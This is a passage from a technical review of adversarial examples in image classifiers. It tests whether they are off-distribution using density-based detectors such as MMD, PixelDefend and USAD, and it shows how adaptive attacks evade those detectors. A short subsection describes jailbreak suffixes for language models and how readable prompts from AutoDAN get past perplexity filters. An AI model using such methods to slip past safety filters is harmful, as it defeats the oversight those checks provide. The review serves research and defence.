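Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points in the network's hidden layer. The network had far fewer adversarial examples after 20 training steps, when it had fitted the clean labels but not the wrong ones, than after 160. On the full MNIST dataset, too, adversarial error grew much faster than test error as Sanyal and colleagues increased the share of random labels.

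*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) strengthens this result by proving that fitting noise can make a model extremely vulnerable even when the true function is robust. Real labelling errors may do less harm than random noise. In the experiments of *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), natural label errors damaged robustness less than uniformly random ones. One possible reason is that people mostly mislabel ambiguous pictures, which are already near the boundary.

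Adversarial training only partly stops a network from fitting wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, or 9,000. An ordinary network fitted every label, whereas an adversarially trained one got 997 training pictures wrong, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network must therefore still have fitted almost 90% of the random labels. Sanyal and colleagues say that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised label errors alone would explain.

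### Sparse regions and transfer between networks

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed against one network also causes another to misclassify. If sparse data leave the decision boundary poorly determined in some regions, separately trained networks should all be unreliable there.

*Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* found that some pictures fool several networks when slight random noise is added, and that adversarial examples made from these pictures transfer much better than others. It hypothesised that the pictures lie in low-density regions where networks are poorly trained. It also introduced an attack that steers perturbations towards lower data density, which improved transfer in every case tested. Only the finding about noise bears on the outlier claim, because the attack concerns where the altered pictures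 end up.

Moving an input towards low density helps only some attacks. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) proposes that moving a picture out of its original distribution helps when the attacker will accept any wrong answer, but that moving it into the distribution of a particular class is better when the attacker wants that class as the answer. Gao, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*, found that networks trained on the same data agree more in the densely sampled regions of each class, and that attacks aimed at a particular class transfer better when they move the input towards that class's dense region.

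*TRS* (2021) proves that accurate classifiers have similar boundaries where data are common, so a perturbation that crosses one classifier's boundary may well cross a second classifier's too. Successful transfer between classifiers is therefore weak evidence that an adversarial example, or the picture it came from, has low density. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) attributes poor transfer to low density, but under a distribution associated with the second classifier rather than the distribution of the data.

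### The same pictures with different pixel values

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the pixel values of whole datasets while keeping the pictures recognisable. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they retrained the networks on each changed dataset, so the test pictures matched the training data.

They smoothed MNIST digits, which blurs the sharp edge between black and white, and "saturated" CIFAR-10, which moves colour values towards 0 or 1. Saturation at level p replaces each value x by

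½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

Level 2 leaves the picture unchanged, and higher levels push the values further apart. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset version | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
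| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Between the original CIFAR-10 and saturation level 16, standard accuracy fell by about two percentage points while robust accuracy rose by 36. Rarity alone cannot explain this, because saturation at these levels maps pictures one-to-one and leaves each as rare as it was.

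The change in scale probably explains some of it. At level 16, colour values of 0.45 and 0.55 become 0.125 and 0.875, so an attacker needs a change of 0.75 instead of 0.1 to turn one into the other. Ding and colleagues found that datasets with larger distances between classes tended to be more robust. But when they rescaled versions of MNIST to have the same average distance between classes, robust accuracy still ranged from 91.3% for a smoothed version to 98.6% for the black-and-white one. They also considered whether saturated pictures are safer because many of their values are already at the limit and can move in only one direction, but letting the attack go beyond the valid range barely changed the results for CIFAR-10.

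Saturation does change the density, because it stretches some parts of pixel space and compresses others, and a defender of the density explanation could point this out. This means, however, that density depends on how the pixels encode a picture as well as on how common the picture is.

Ding and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which no point is an outlier, because the points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. If the class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½, an attacker who can move every coordinate by up to ε succeeds on a fraction 2ε of points. If the class depends on whether the sum of all the coordinates exceeds d/2, the attacker succeeds on at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). A perfect classifier exists in both cases, but with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and ε = 8/255, the attacker succeeds on about 6% of points in the first case and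 at least 91% in the second.

These results concern a dataset's average robustness, whereas the outlier claim is about which inputs within it are easiest to attack. Rare pictures could be the most vulnerable in every version of CIFAR-10, even though the average changes so much between versions. Testing this would require following individual pictures across versions and comparing their adversarial distances.

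## Testing whether adversarial examples follow the data distribution

The off-distribution claim is about the altered picture, x + δ, so tests of it compare adversarial examples with clean inputs. Since the true density of photographs is unknown, every test relies on a substitute, such as the similarity between two batches of pictures or the probability under a model trained to imitate the data. A result supports the claim only to the extent that the substitute is good.

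### Comparing one batch with another

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a batch of adversarial examples could have come from the same distribution as a batch of training data. Their test uses a similarity function k(x, y), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. From two batches, X and Y, it computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

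MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y),

where x and x′ come from X, and y and y′ from Y. If both batches come from the same distribution, inputs are about as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. To decide how large a value is suspicious, the researchers resampled the data 10,000 times and looked at how the statistic varies when there is no real difference. They set the threshold so that about 5% of clean batches would fail.

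They repeated each test on 200 random pairs of batches and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests found a difference. For a neural network on MNIST, they needed 50 adversarial examples to detect Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, with each pixel changed by up to 0.275, and 100 to detect an attack that alters only the most influential pixels, about 16 per digit. Batches of 10 to 50 were enough for the attacks they tested on a set of Android apps and a set of medical measurements.

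The test could not confidently detect one attack, even with 500 adversarial examples. The attack targeted a decision tree, a classifier that checks single pixels in sequence, and changed about one pixel per digit. The adversarial examples had an average MMD of 0.100 from the training data, compared with 0.105 for unaltered digits. The tree was a poor classifier, with 67.4% accuracy on clean digits, but the case still shows that an attack can succeed without producing a difference that this test can detect.

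Harmless changes can also produce large differences. Blurring the digits gave an MMD of 1.021, more than any of the attacks, and mirroring them gave 0.306, about the same as a weak version of the one-step attack. The test detects that a batch is different, whether or not the difference would mislead a classifier.

A difference between batches also doesn't show that any particular input is abnormal. If a hundred throws of a die all come up six, the die is almost certainly loaded, but a six is still an ordinary throw. Similarly, a batch of adversarial examples could differ from the data because it contains too many pictures of one kind, each of which might have occurred naturally. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial.

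This also weakens their theoretical argument for the off-distribution claim. They reason that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because the classifier would otherwise get them right. But a classifier with 99% accuracy still gets 1% of clean inputs wrong. A large enough batch of only those mistakes would also fail the test, even though every input came from the data distribution, because selecting inputs the classifier gets wrong changes the distribution of the batch.

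Gondara (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Density Ratio Estimates*, tried to reduce the batch to a single input. The method estimates the ratio of two densities, p(x)/q(x), from samples without estimating either density separately. Two batches of clean inputs should give a ratio near 1. With 100 MNIST digits in each batch, the average ratio was 1.30 for clean against clean, and 20.70 for clean against adversarial when the one-step attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3. With a limit of 0.1, the adversarial figure was only 1.83.

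Gondara compared 100 clean digits with one adversarial digit, found an average ratio of 22.16, and concluded that the method can detect even a single adversarial example. However, comparing 100 clean digits with one clean digit gave an average of 6.48, well above the baseline of 1. If each average comes from 100 runs, as in the main experiments, the reported confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 6.5 in both cases. The averages are then only about two and a half standard deviations apart, so some clean digits would look much like adversarial ones. This was also an easy version of the problem, because the perturbation limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

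### Judging one input at a time

To address the batch problem, Grosse and colleagues added an "outlier" class to their digit classifier's ten existing classes. They trained an ordinary network, attacked it, and then trained a new network on a mixture of two-thirds clean digits and one-third adversarial digits labelled as outliers. When they attacked the new network, it classified as outliers 99.9% of one-step adversarial examples at a limit of 0.3, and 83.8% of those from the attack on influential pixels. It also misclassified about 0.5% of clean digits as outliers.

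Detection depended heavily on which attack supplied the training examples for the outlier class. A network trained only on one-step examples assigned 9.6% of the influential-pixel examples to the outlier class and misclassified the other 90.4%. A network trained on influential-pixel examples detected 96.6% of one-step examples at a limit of 0.275. If the outlier class had captured everything outside the data distribution, the choice of attack should not have mattered much. It seems to have learned the traces of the attacks it was trained on, and some of these traces are more general than others.

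A detector can avoid this dependence by modelling only the clean data. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, did so using the activations in a network's last hidden layer, φ(x). Given an input x that the network assigns to class t, they computed

K(x) = Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ),

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ of class t and σ sets how quickly an input's influence fades with distance. This is a kernel density estimate, the same idea as the sum of bell-shaped bumps that Jiang and colleagues used in pixel space. A low score means that the input has landed in the region for class t but far from the training inputs of that class.

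The experiment perturbed test images that the network had classified correctly and compared the density at each adversarial example with the density at its original. If attacks had no systematic effect on density, it would be lower at the adversarial example in about half of the pairs.

| Attack | Density fell, MNIST | Density fell, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 95.6% | 70.1% |
| Repeated steps, stopped at the first error | 98.0% | 76.4% |
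| Repeated steps, continued well past the first error | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| Changes to the most influential pixels | 98.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 98.4% | 92.4% |

Adversarial examples tend to have lower density than the original pictures. Most also had lower density than a copy of the same picture with random noise of the same size, so such noise does not explain the fall. But on CIFAR-10, almost a quarter of the examples from the attack that stopped at the first error had a density at least as high as their originals. That attack fooled the network on more than 99% of pictures, so it could succeed without lowering the density.

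These percentages also overstate how easy detection would be, because a defender never sees the original picture and has to tell an adversarial example from clean inputs in general, whose densities vary. Feinman and colleagues combined density with a measure of uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by running the network 50 times with random units switched off and recording how much its output varied. The combined detector ranked a random adversarial example above a random clean or noisy input 92.6% of the time on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. It had been trained on examples of the same attacks to learn how to weigh the two measures.

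The two measures can give opposite results. When the repeated-step attack continued well past the first error on CIFAR-10, density fell for 98.8% of pictures, but uncertainty rose for only 4.0%. The attack had moved the pictures to places where there were few training pictures nearby and the network's wrong answer was stable. Low density in this sense is therefore different from being close to the decision boundary.

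Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used the distances to an input's neighbours in another way. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, while in a solid block it takes in eight times as many. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates this rate of growth as a number of dimensions. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

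LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

Ma and colleagues computed local intrinsic dimensionality from the activations in a network's layers. They expected it to be higher for adversarial examples, because a point off the data manifold can vary in directions that the data do not, and they reported that it was.

This is evidence about the manifold more than about density. Multiplying every distance by ten makes the neighbourhood far sparser but leaves the ratios rᵢ/r_k, and so the estimate of local dimensionality, unchanged. An unusual photograph in a sparse part of the manifold could therefore have the same local dimensionality as an ordinary one.

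### Likelihood and repair

Song, Nowozin and colleagues came closest to testing the off-distribution claim as it is usually stated. In *PixelDefend* (2017), they trained a generative model called PixelCNN on clean pictures only. PixelCNN goes through a picture in a fixed order and predicts the probability of each colour value from the values before it. Multiplying these predictions gives a likelihood for the whole picture:

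p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The model has no information about the classifier or the attack. To judge one input, Song and colleagues ranked its likelihood among those of the N training pictures and computed

p-value = (1 + number of training pictures with likelihood no higher than the input's) / (N + 1).

A picture that is less likely than 99% of the CIFAR-10 training set has a p-value of about 0.01. For clean test pictures, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if the model has not memorised its training set.

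Song and colleagues then changed each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. All the attacks they tried systematically lowered the likelihoods. The p-values of one-step and repeated-step adversarial examples clustered near zero. Examples from DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for small perturbations, had p-values closer to those of clean images but still clearly different.

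The likelihoods of adversarial examples were typically several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean pictures, but this is a smaller difference than it sounds. If a faint pattern makes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture a tenth of a bit harder to predict, the likelihood of the whole picture falls by a factor of about 10^92. A model of this kind is very sensitive to any speckle that does not fit the surrounding pixels, whether or not the speckle affects a classifier.

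Random noise of up to 8 per colour value also made the pictures clearly improbable under PixelCNN, but it only lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 87%. The one-step attack with the same limit lowered it to 15%. A low likelihood is therefore not enough to cause an error, and a lack of training data in such regions is at best an incomplete explanation of why classifiers fail. Song and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to a bias shared by many neural networks.

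The test is also one-sided, because only pictures that are less likely than the training data get a low p-value. It would give a p-value of 1 to the shrunken Gaussian sample described earlier, which lies outside the typical set despite its very high density. Song and colleagues note that PixelCNN is good at detecting changes that lower a picture's probability but much worse at detecting changes that raise it.

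Song and colleagues then used the model to repair pictures. The procedure goes through a CIFAR-10 picture one colour value at a time. It replaces each value with the one within 16 of the original to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, given the values already repaired. The unmodified classifier then classifies the repaired picture. If adversarial examples cause errors because they are improbable, making them more probable should restore the right answer.

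It often did. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 when the attack can change each colour value by at most 8. For comparison, it includes feature squeezing, a simpler defence that reduces the number of colours and smooths the picture without using any model of the data.

| Attack | No defence | Feature squeezing | PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 85% |
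| Random noise | 87% | 82% | 83% |
| One gradient step | 15% | 20% | 46% |
| Repeated steps | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 75% | 80% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 78% | 78% |

Feature squeezing did almost as well as PixelDefend against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Almost any disturbance apparently undoes these perturbations, so the recovery is little evidence about likelihood. PixelDefend's model of the data did make a difference against the one-step and repeated-step attacks, so those results are better evidence that moving an image back towards the data helps. Combining a version of PixelDefend with adversarial training gave 70% accuracy under the worst attack, compared with 32% for the best adversarially trained network without it.

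The attacks in these comparisons targeted the classifier without accounting for the repair. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the two together, but the gradients vanished over the long chain of computations, and the attack returned the original pictures unchanged. After ten hours of computation, 100 attempts had failed. They took this as a sign that such adversarial examples are hard to find, though it could equally mean that their attack was unsuited to the problem.

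### Spread and stability in small batches

Researchers have continued to develop statistical tests on batches, partly because these tests can guarantee a limit on false alarms, which detectors for single inputs usually cannot. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe a provider that keeps a set of clean reference inputs and compares each new window of queries with it. An alarm would lead to closer inspection or other defences.

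Most such tests still use the MMD, but now compute it from a classifier's hidden-layer features. Zhou and colleagues measured the power of one such test, meaning the share of adversarial batches it flags. Its power was 91% for batches of 100 inputs, 78% for batches of 50, and 59% for batches of 20.

The test loses power on smaller batches because their averages fluctuate more. The MMD is the distance between the average positions of two batches, after the similarity function has mapped each input into a much larger space. The fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so an average of 20 inputs fluctuates about 2.2 times as much as an average of 100. The threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 5%, so a modest shift in the average no longer exceeds it. Zhou and colleagues also found that adversarial batches were markedly more spread out than clean ones even where their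 MMD values overlapped, a difference that a test aimed mainly at the average uses poorly.

They therefore designed two other statistics. Variance discrepancy measures how spread out each batch is in the classifier's last hidden layer. With the similarity function ℓ they used, which equals 1 for identical inputs, the spread of a batch Z is

V(Z) = 1 − average ℓ(z, z′) over all pairs of different inputs in Z,

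and the statistic is (V(X) − V(Y))². A tightly clustered batch has a V near 0.

The other statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures how unstable each input is. Zhou and colleagues add random noise to every picture 200 times and record the hidden-layer features each time. They summarise these in a covariance matrix Σₓ, which describes how much the features vary and which of them vary together. They compare the matrices from the two batches using the MMD formula, with matrices in place of pictures. They reason that attacks leave pictures near a decision boundary, where features that affect the classification should respond more to noise.

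USAD combines the two statistics, accounting for how they vary together on clean data. To set the threshold, it pools the reference inputs and the queries, repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups, and recalculates the combined statistic each time. If the queries are clean, the original grouping is like any other shuffle, so its statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the recalculated values at most 5% of the time.

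Zhou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 against a repeated-step attack with a max norm of 4/255, half the usual bound. With only 10 adversarial inputs per batch, the MMD test on hidden-layer features had a power of 29%, and the best of several improved MMD tests reached 75%. USAD had a power of 100%. Variance discrepancy alone also had a power of 100%, while the covariance statistic had 49%, so almost all the gain in this experiment came from measuring the spread.

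Statistical power falls when perturbations are smaller. At 1/255 and with 50 inputs per batch, variance discrepancy flagged 79% of batches from the one-step attack but 26% of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The one-step attack changed the spread about three times as much as AutoAttack. The strength of the statistical evidence depends on how many detectable changes an attack makes, and a crude attack can make more than a sophisticated one.

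The test's power also falls when adversarial examples are a small share of the queries. With a perturbation of 8/255, a reference set of 100 and one adversarial example in every ten queries, USAD flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. With one in fifty, it never flagged more than about 11% of batches. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the share of adversarial examples requires about four times as much data for the same power. The relevant amount of data is nm/(n + m), for n reference inputs and m queries. With 100 reference inputs, this stays below 100 however many queries arrive, so a defender would have to enlarge the reference set as well.

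As with the earlier MMD test, a harmless change in the data can trigger an alarm. Zhou and colleagues checked this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean pictures made to resemble CIFAR-10. Variance discrepancy flagged 9.75% of these batches and the covariance statistic 7.77%, both above the nominal limit of 5%. Adversarial batches at 4/255 were much further from the reference data. When they raised the thresholds so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches caused an alarm, both statistics still detected over 99% of the attacks. But CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift, and a new camera or a change in the weather might alter the features more. The guarantee on false alarms covers only queries from the same distribution as the reference set.

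USAD shows that adversarial and clean batches usually differ in more than their averages. Zhou and colleagues interpret the change in spread as a sign that attacks push pictures off the data manifold. But the statistic measures how the pictures are arranged inside the classifier under attack, not their distance from a manifold, and attacks are designed to move pictures within that arrangement.

### When the attacker also aims to look normal

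Standard attacks do not optimise for how probable an image is. Most small changes to a photograph make it less like a photograph, so it is unsurprising that adversarial examples usually score low on density. To find out whether misclassification requires low density, researchers need an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

Gondara hid a one-step attack from this test simply by shrinking the perturbation until the estimated density ratio was almost the same as for clean data. The resulting examples still fooled the classifier, and its accuracy rose only slightly.

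Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Song and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed both the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues and the detector of Feinman and colleagues. Grosse and colleagues added a note to their paper conceding that attacks based on optimisation defeat their approach, though these attacks need more computation. Carlini and Wagner also found that 80% of adversarial examples scored higher than the original pictures under one density score. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, so adversarial examples do not consistently score higher or lower than the originals.

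In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) broke several defences, including PixelDefend, with attacks that do not need gradients. The vanishing gradients that stopped Song and colleagues' own attack therefore did not mean that PixelDefend was secure.

USAD has been more robust, but only partly. Zhou and colleagues modified the repeated-step attack to also minimise whichever statistic the defender was using, keeping the perturbation limit at 4/255.

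| Statistic | Power, ordinary attack, 10 inputs | Power, adaptive attack, 10 inputs | Power, adaptive attack, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 49% | 39% | 91% |
| USAD (both) | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The attacker could easily disguise the spread but had more trouble disguising the response to noise. Combining the two signals helped because the attacker had to suppress both at once. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that large batches will reveal even adaptive attacks.

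USAD did much worse against a different adaptive attack, which kept the Euclidean length of the perturbation as small as possible while trying to fool the classifier and evade the detector. The average length was only 0.072, whereas changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 4/255 gives a length of 0.87 on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale. USAD's detection rate fell to 44.8%, even with 50 adversarial inputs per batch. A recent detector for single inputs caught none of the same attack's examples. Like a measured robust accuracy, a detection rate under one adaptive attack is only an upper bound on the rate under a better one.

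The off-distribution claim still holds as a description of common attacks. Adversarial examples made without regard to density usually have lower density than clean inputs by most of the scores tried so far, and batches of them are often easy to recognise. But an input doesn't need low density to be misclassified, because attackers can find examples that fool the classifier and score as normal. Low density isn't sufficient for misclassification either, since inputs with random noise added can have low density and still be classified correctly.

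A supporter of the claim could reply that adaptive examples are still improbable under the true distribution and only exploit errors in the density model. This may well be right in many cases, since neural density models can have weak spots too. But it makes the claim much harder to test, because any example that scores as normal can then be counted as a failure of the score. It also gives up the practical benefit of being able to recognise attacks by measuring density. Scores alone cannot show whether a small perturbation has to move an input away from the data, because that depends partly on geometry.

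### Perplexity of attack prompts

The same idea applies to language models, which assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the ones before it, much as PixelCNN does with colour values. The perplexity of a prompt with n tokens is

exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

which is high when the text is hard to predict. Some attacks append a string of apparent gibberish, found by automated search, to a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

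*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) found that prompts with such strings had extremely high perplexity under GPT-2, a small older language model. But many kinds of ordinary prompt also scored high, so a simple threshold caused too many false alarms. A classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length largely fixed this and caught most of the attacks. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) then generated attack prompts that read like normal text, and these got past defences based on perplexity. High perplexity therefore comes from one way of searching for attack prompts, and attackers can avoid it by searching among readable ones.

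## How small perturbations leave the data, and when they stay within it

Whether a small perturbation takes a picture away from the data depends on its direction as well as its size. Photographs differ widely in overall brightness, for example, but almost never contain a fine checkerboard of lighter and darker pixels. A training set therefore provides plenty of evidence about how a classifier should respond to brightness, but almost none about the checkerboard.

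### Directions in which the data barely vary

This effect is exact in a linear classifier. Gradient descent changes the weights w by adding or subtracting multiples of the training pictures, so if every training picture has a value of zero in some direction, w never changes in that direction. The classifier keeps its random initial response to that direction, and an attacker can exploit it, as with height in the earlier circle example. Deep networks are more complicated, but their training data also constrain them very little in such directions.

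A step that barely changes the pixels can still lower the density enormously if the data vary little in that direction. If the data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in some direction, moving a distance s from the mean along it lowers the log density by s²/(2σ²) nats. Where σ is 1, a step of 0.1 from the mean lowers the log density by 0.005 nats, which reduces the density by half a percent. Where σ is 0.01, the same step lowers the log density by 50 nats, which reduces the density by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

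Real pictures can vary even less than that. Salvatore and colleagues found directions in which the variance of CIFAR-10 trucks is below 0.000001, a standard deviation of less than 0.001. If trucks followed a Gaussian distribution, a step of 8/255 from the mean in one such direction would lower the log-likelihood by almost 500 nats. The usual attack bound allows a perturbation 55 times as long as that step, so the large falls in likelihood that Song and colleagues measured are unsurprising.

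*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* argues that trained decision boundaries are tilted relative to the data and pass close to it in directions of low variance. Suppose two classes have means of −1 and +1 in a direction x₁, with standard deviation 0.2. In a second direction x₂, both have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. An upright boundary at x₁ = 0 is 1 unit from the centre of each class. A tilted boundary at x₁ + 20x₂ = 0 still classifies 99.98% of inputs correctly, but is only 0.05 units from each centre.

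Crossing the tilted boundary by the shortest route lowers the log density by 12.4 nats, compared with 12.5 for the upright one. Both routes are about five standard deviations long, so they go almost equally far from the data, although one is twenty times shorter in pixels. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of proposed explanations, reports a suggestion that this kind of tilt is a form of overfitting, which regularisation (such as a penalty on large weights) could reduce.

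Like PixelDefend, newer "purification" defences try to move attacked pictures back towards the data, but they use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, write that the best-known method, DiffPure, was first reported to have 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks later lowered this to about 46%, and an evaluation that controlled the model's internal randomness to 16.8%.

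Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved adversarial pictures further from the originals. One standard procedure increased the average Euclidean distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of this movement came from the model's random noise. When they held the noise fixed, purification shrank the radius of a group of perturbed copies of a picture from about 1.0 to 0.24. The model compressed perturbations off the manifold and largely preserved those along it. Models that compressed more gave a larger genuine gain in robustness.

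This is decent evidence that off-manifold directions matter, but it counts against the idea that a picture becomes safe once it resembles the data again. Purification brought the distribution of adversarial pictures closer to that of clean ones, yet the methods that brought them closer were not reliably more robust.

### Pockets and linear responses

Random leftover responses would differ from one network to the next, so they can't explain why adversarial examples transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and found that a relatively large fraction of examples made for a network trained on one half also fooled networks trained on the other. Between different networks trained on the same digits, transfer rates ranged from 2% to 87%. They concluded that adversarial examples are not just a result of overfitting to a particular training set. Transfer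 is also hard to reconcile with their description of adversarial examples as low-probability pockets, since accidental pockets in separate networks would rarely coincide.

Their evidence for pockets was that random noise is a very poor attack. On one small MNIST network, adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training digits to zero, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

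But random noise could also miss the errors if they filled everything beyond a flat boundary, which is half the space. A perturbation of 0.058 per pixel on a 784-pixel digit has a total length of 1.62. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel is longer overall, but its length is spread over all 784 directions, so it typically moves the digit only 0.1 towards or away from the boundary, about a sixteenth of the distance needed.

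The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues predicts large error regions of this kind. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) credits such regions with making adversarial examples both abundant and transferable. For a linear classifier that outputs sign(w·x), *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a perturbed input that exactly reverses the score:

x′ = x − 2 · |w·x| · sign(w·x) · sign(w) / ‖w‖₁,

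where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Every number in the picture changes by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁. If w points in a random direction, positive and negative terms in w·x mostly cancel, while the terms in ‖w‖₁ all add up. The change needed is then typically about 2.5/√n of the picture's root-mean-square pixel value. That is 4.5% for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.65% for a full-size ImageNet photograph. The argument does not depend on whether the picture is common or rare.

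Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack as evidence that neural networks, though not linear, are close to it. The attack fooled a maxout network on 89.4% of examples, and the network's average confidence in its answers was 97.6%.

One good objection is that some linear classifiers are robust, such as the one in Ding and colleagues' cube that depends only on the first coordinate. Another, from Salvatore and colleagues, is that repeated-step attacks work much better than one-step attacks, which suggests that local curvature matters too.

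Later, Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that even untrained networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The simplest case is a fully connected network with d inputs and suitably symmetric activation functions. For any fixed input x, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), either the output is exactly zero or a change of at most τ/√(d − 2) times the length of x reverses its sign. With τ = 12, the probability is at least about 98%, and the change is at most 22% of the length of x when d = 3,072 and 3% when d = 150,528.

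These networks have no training data, so x cannot be an outlier and the perturbation cannot leave the data. The result is weaker for convolutional networks, where d is the number of channels at each position. An ordinary colour photograph has three channels, which is too few for a useful guarantee. The theorem also does not show that trained networks fail for the same reason.

### Predictive but fragile features

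Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial vulnerability to real patterns in the data. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, they define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

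It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can easily reverse it with a small perturbation. A faint texture might be one such feature. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour a more robust feature, such as the shape of an ear, over the texture.

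To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only robust features. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until both pictures produced similar activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. A new network trained on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy on the normal test set and was fairly robust. When they used a standard network to build the pictures instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. They got the same results when the new network had a different architecture. A network's vulnerability therefore depends on the patterns in its training set as well as on how it learns.

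Their second experiment kept only the non-robust features. They took a training picture, say of a dog, chose a target class such as "cat", and perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although people would still see a dog. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

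In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class at random, so the new network could not predict a picture's label from its visible content. A network relying on that content would get about 10% of CIFAR-10's test pictures right, the same as guessing. In the other version, they gave each class a fixed wrong target. If dogs were always labelled "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would classify real dogs as cats and score close to 0%. But they report good accuracy on the original test set. The new network could only have learned this from the perturbations, which must have contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs.

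A pure outlier account has trouble explaining why training on adversarial examples can teach a network about ordinary pictures. If these examples were merely mistakes in regions with little data, they should teach it little. Shared features also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because separate networks trained on similar data would learn to use the same fragile patterns.

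But the experiment does not refute either claim about atypical inputs. A picture with the shape of a dog and the texture of a cat may almost never occur naturally, which would make it off-distribution even though each feature is common. The experiment also did not compare pictures by how easy they were to attack, so unusual pictures might still need smaller perturbations, perhaps because their robust features are weaker.

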